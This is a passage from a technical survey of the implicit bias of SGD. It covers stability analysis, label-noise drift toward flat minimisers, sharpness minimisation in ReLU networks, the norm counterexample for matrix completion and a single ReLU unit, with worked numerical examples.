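This additional restriction weakens as batches grow. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size never raises the largest stable step size, and finds that with moderate batches the largest stable step size is already close to that of full gradient descent. The example with 100 separate directions is extreme because its largest stable step size grows only in proportion to the batch size.

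Instability can force a run out of one basin and into another, as in the example with two minimisers. If the curvature varies along a connected set of minimisers, an unstable run may instead move to a flatter part of the same set. Stability rules out some minimisers but doesn't determine which of the rest training reaches. The analysis suits squared loss better than cross-entropy, whose curvature shrinks towards zero as the network's predictions become more confident.

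Stability guarantees generalisation only in particular models. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) covers networks with one input variable trained with large step sizes. In practice, the gain in test accuracy can be small. Wu, Ma and E took a Fashion-MNIST solution with 80.0% test accuracy and continued training with settings that made it unstable. Training moved away from that solution, as predicted, but test accuracy reached only 80.3% to 80.7%. The stability condition can also exclude good solutions, since the minimisers that Fan and colleagues obtained from larger datasets generalised better but were sharper on the small dataset.

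### How label noise moves the weights

The label noise that Damian and colleagues analysed keeps SGD moving in a consistent direction even after it has fitted the data. In a two-weight example, the model predicts a·b and the target is 1, so the minimisers are the points where ab = 1. At these points, the Hessian of the loss ½(ab − 1)² has eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The curvature is therefore 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest minimiser with positive weights.

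Let r be the model's error, including the random noise in the label. One step subtracts ηrb from a and ηra from b. Multiplying out the squares gives

a² − b² (after the step) = (1 − η²r²)·(a² − b²).

Without noise, r is zero at a perfect fit and the weights don't change. With noise of +δ or −δ, r² is about δ² either way. The pushes across the valley cancel out, but every step reduces the difference between a² and b², so the weights drift along the set of minimisers towards (1, 1). With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, halving the difference takes about 27,000 steps.

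In this model the drift cannot improve generalisation, since every point with ab = 1 gives the same prediction. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that drift can help in a diagonal network with βᵢ = vᵢ². The proof assumes standard normal inputs and a true rule that adds up r of the d inputs. With at least on the order of r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD with label noise recovers the true rule even from very large initial weights. The proof also requires strong noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages.

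Label noise works here because it changes each weight in proportion to the weight's size. Raising a weight by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves 99% of it, so weights that the data do not support shrink towards zero. Gaussian noise of a fixed size does not shrink weights this way. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, with few examples, weights trained with Gaussian noise drift without settling, even when the true rule is zero. They saw a similar difference in an image network trained on CIFAR-100 with large batches, where label noise raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points and Gaussian noise by about 2.

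Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the drift for general models whose minimisers form a smooth set. As the step size η goes to zero, SGD with label noise first reaches this set, then moves along it for about 1/η² steps in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian fastest. The drift stays within one basin because jumping to another would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, SGD instead follows a random walk along the set, with a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues.

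For the diagonal network with both uᵢ and vᵢ, Li, Wang and Arora proved that on the order of k·log d examples are enough for training with label noise to learn a rule that uses k of d inputs. The result holds for inputs that are standard normal or random signs, and from almost any starting point. Gradient descent in the kernel regime needs on the order of d examples. With a tenth as many examples as inputs, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

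This result depends on the assumption about the inputs. In this model, the trace of the Hessian is a weighted sum of the absolute values of the βᵢ, with larger weights for coordinates where the inputs are larger. With random inputs and enough examples, the weights are nearly equal and the flattest fit is the sparse one. With the single training input (2, 1) from the earlier example, the lowest trace is 16 for the true rule (1, 0) but only 8 for (0, 2). Label noise would therefore move the model towards (0, 2), whose squared error on the input (0, 1) is 4, compared with 0.16 for the dense fit.

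*Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) finds that label noise in diagonal linear networks acts like a smaller initialisation scale, but that too much noise slows training or prevents convergence. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) extends the analysis to a class of two-layer networks, where label-noise SGD approaches the zero-loss set exponentially fast. SGD then drifts to the flattest solutions in that set rather than stopping at a local minimum of sharpness.

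### Flattest minimisers that do not generalise

Even a method that always finds the flattest minimiser may fail to generalise. Wen, Li and Ma proved this for two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023). As in Harwani's construction, the target is the product of the first two of d inputs, each 1 or −1. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained the networks with SAM on 100 examples, one at a time, with d = 30.

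| Network | Do all the flattest minimisers generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

When the networks have bias terms, the flattest minimisers include counterparts of both Harwani's memorising network, which has one unit for each training example, and Harwani's generalising network, which has four units.

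Wen and colleagues also proved that no fit can be flatter than these two. Suppose one unit is active on an example, with signal h and output weight c. To fit the example, c·h must be 1 or −1. The squared gradient of the output is c²(d + 1) + h², which is at least 2√(d + 1). This bound holds whether the unit responds to one example or to a quarter of all inputs. For d = 30, the lowest possible trace of the Hessian is about 22.3, and both networks reach it.

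Removing the bias terms rules out the memorising network. A unit without a bias is active on exactly one of x and −x, unless its signal is zero for both, so it cannot respond to a single input and ignore all the others. Wen and colleagues proved that every flattest minimiser of the network without biases generalises when the number of training examples is on the order of d·log d.

In the network with bias terms, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. With layer normalisation, SAM reached a generalising solution even though equally flat memorising solutions exist. Flatness cannot explain this result, so something else about the training must favour the generalising solution. What that is remains unexplained. The theorems also don't establish whether the flattest solutions lie in one basin or several.

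### Selection that no norm describes

Since least squares and diagonal networks both end in minimising some function of the learned rule, researchers hoped to find a suitable norm for every network. For matrix completion, the leading conjecture was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches its principal directions). Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, gave a counterexample with a matrix of two rows and two columns:

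(m, 1) and (1, 0).

The training data are the three known entries, and the model is a product of two or more weight matrices. The nuclear norm is smallest at m = 0, where both singular values are 1. At m = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is large but very close to rank one.

Training often moves towards large m. With infinitesimal steps and suitably balanced starting weights, the determinant of the product never changes sign. If it starts positive, as it does at least half the time under the paper's random starts, it stays positive. When the two entries with target 1 are almost right and the entry with target 0 is still e, the determinant is about m·e − 1, so m·e must exceed 1. When e has fallen to 0.01, m must be above 100. As the loss approaches zero, m grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix.

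Training here cannot cross from a positive to a negative determinant, so the starting weights determine which of two regions it stays in. Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent lowers rank rather than any norm, and their experiments with a related nonlinear network also produced low-rank solutions. This would help when the true matrix has low rank, but that is an assumption about the data. Their result concerns gradient descent, whereas Alexander and colleagues proved theorems about random sampling for the same kind of model, including versions with tanh or sine units.

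### Regression with a ReLU unit

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows how far the smallest-norm result holds for a single unit that outputs ReLU(w·x). It proves that, under its assumptions on the data, the set of examples that activate the unit stops changing after some step. From then on, training is ordinary least squares on those examples, so it ends at the fit nearest to the weights at that step, rather than the one nearest to zero.

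Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target −1. The unit cannot output a negative number, so its best output on the second example is 0. Training starts at (0.1, 0.1) with a step size of 0.2 and a loss of half the squared error. The first step takes the second weight from 0.1 to −0.12. The second example no longer activates the unit, so this weight never changes again, and training ends at (1, −0.12). The smallest-norm minimiser is (1, 0). On the new input (1, −1), the trained solution predicts 1.12 and the smallest-norm solution predicts 1.

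Both solutions belong to the same connected set of minimisers, and the early steps determine where in that set training ends. But if the first weight had started at −0.1 and the second at −0.12, neither example would have activated the unit. The gradient would have been zero, and the weights would have stayed at their initial values, which do not fit the first example. The smallest-norm result therefore requires conditions on the initial weights even for a single nonlinear unit.
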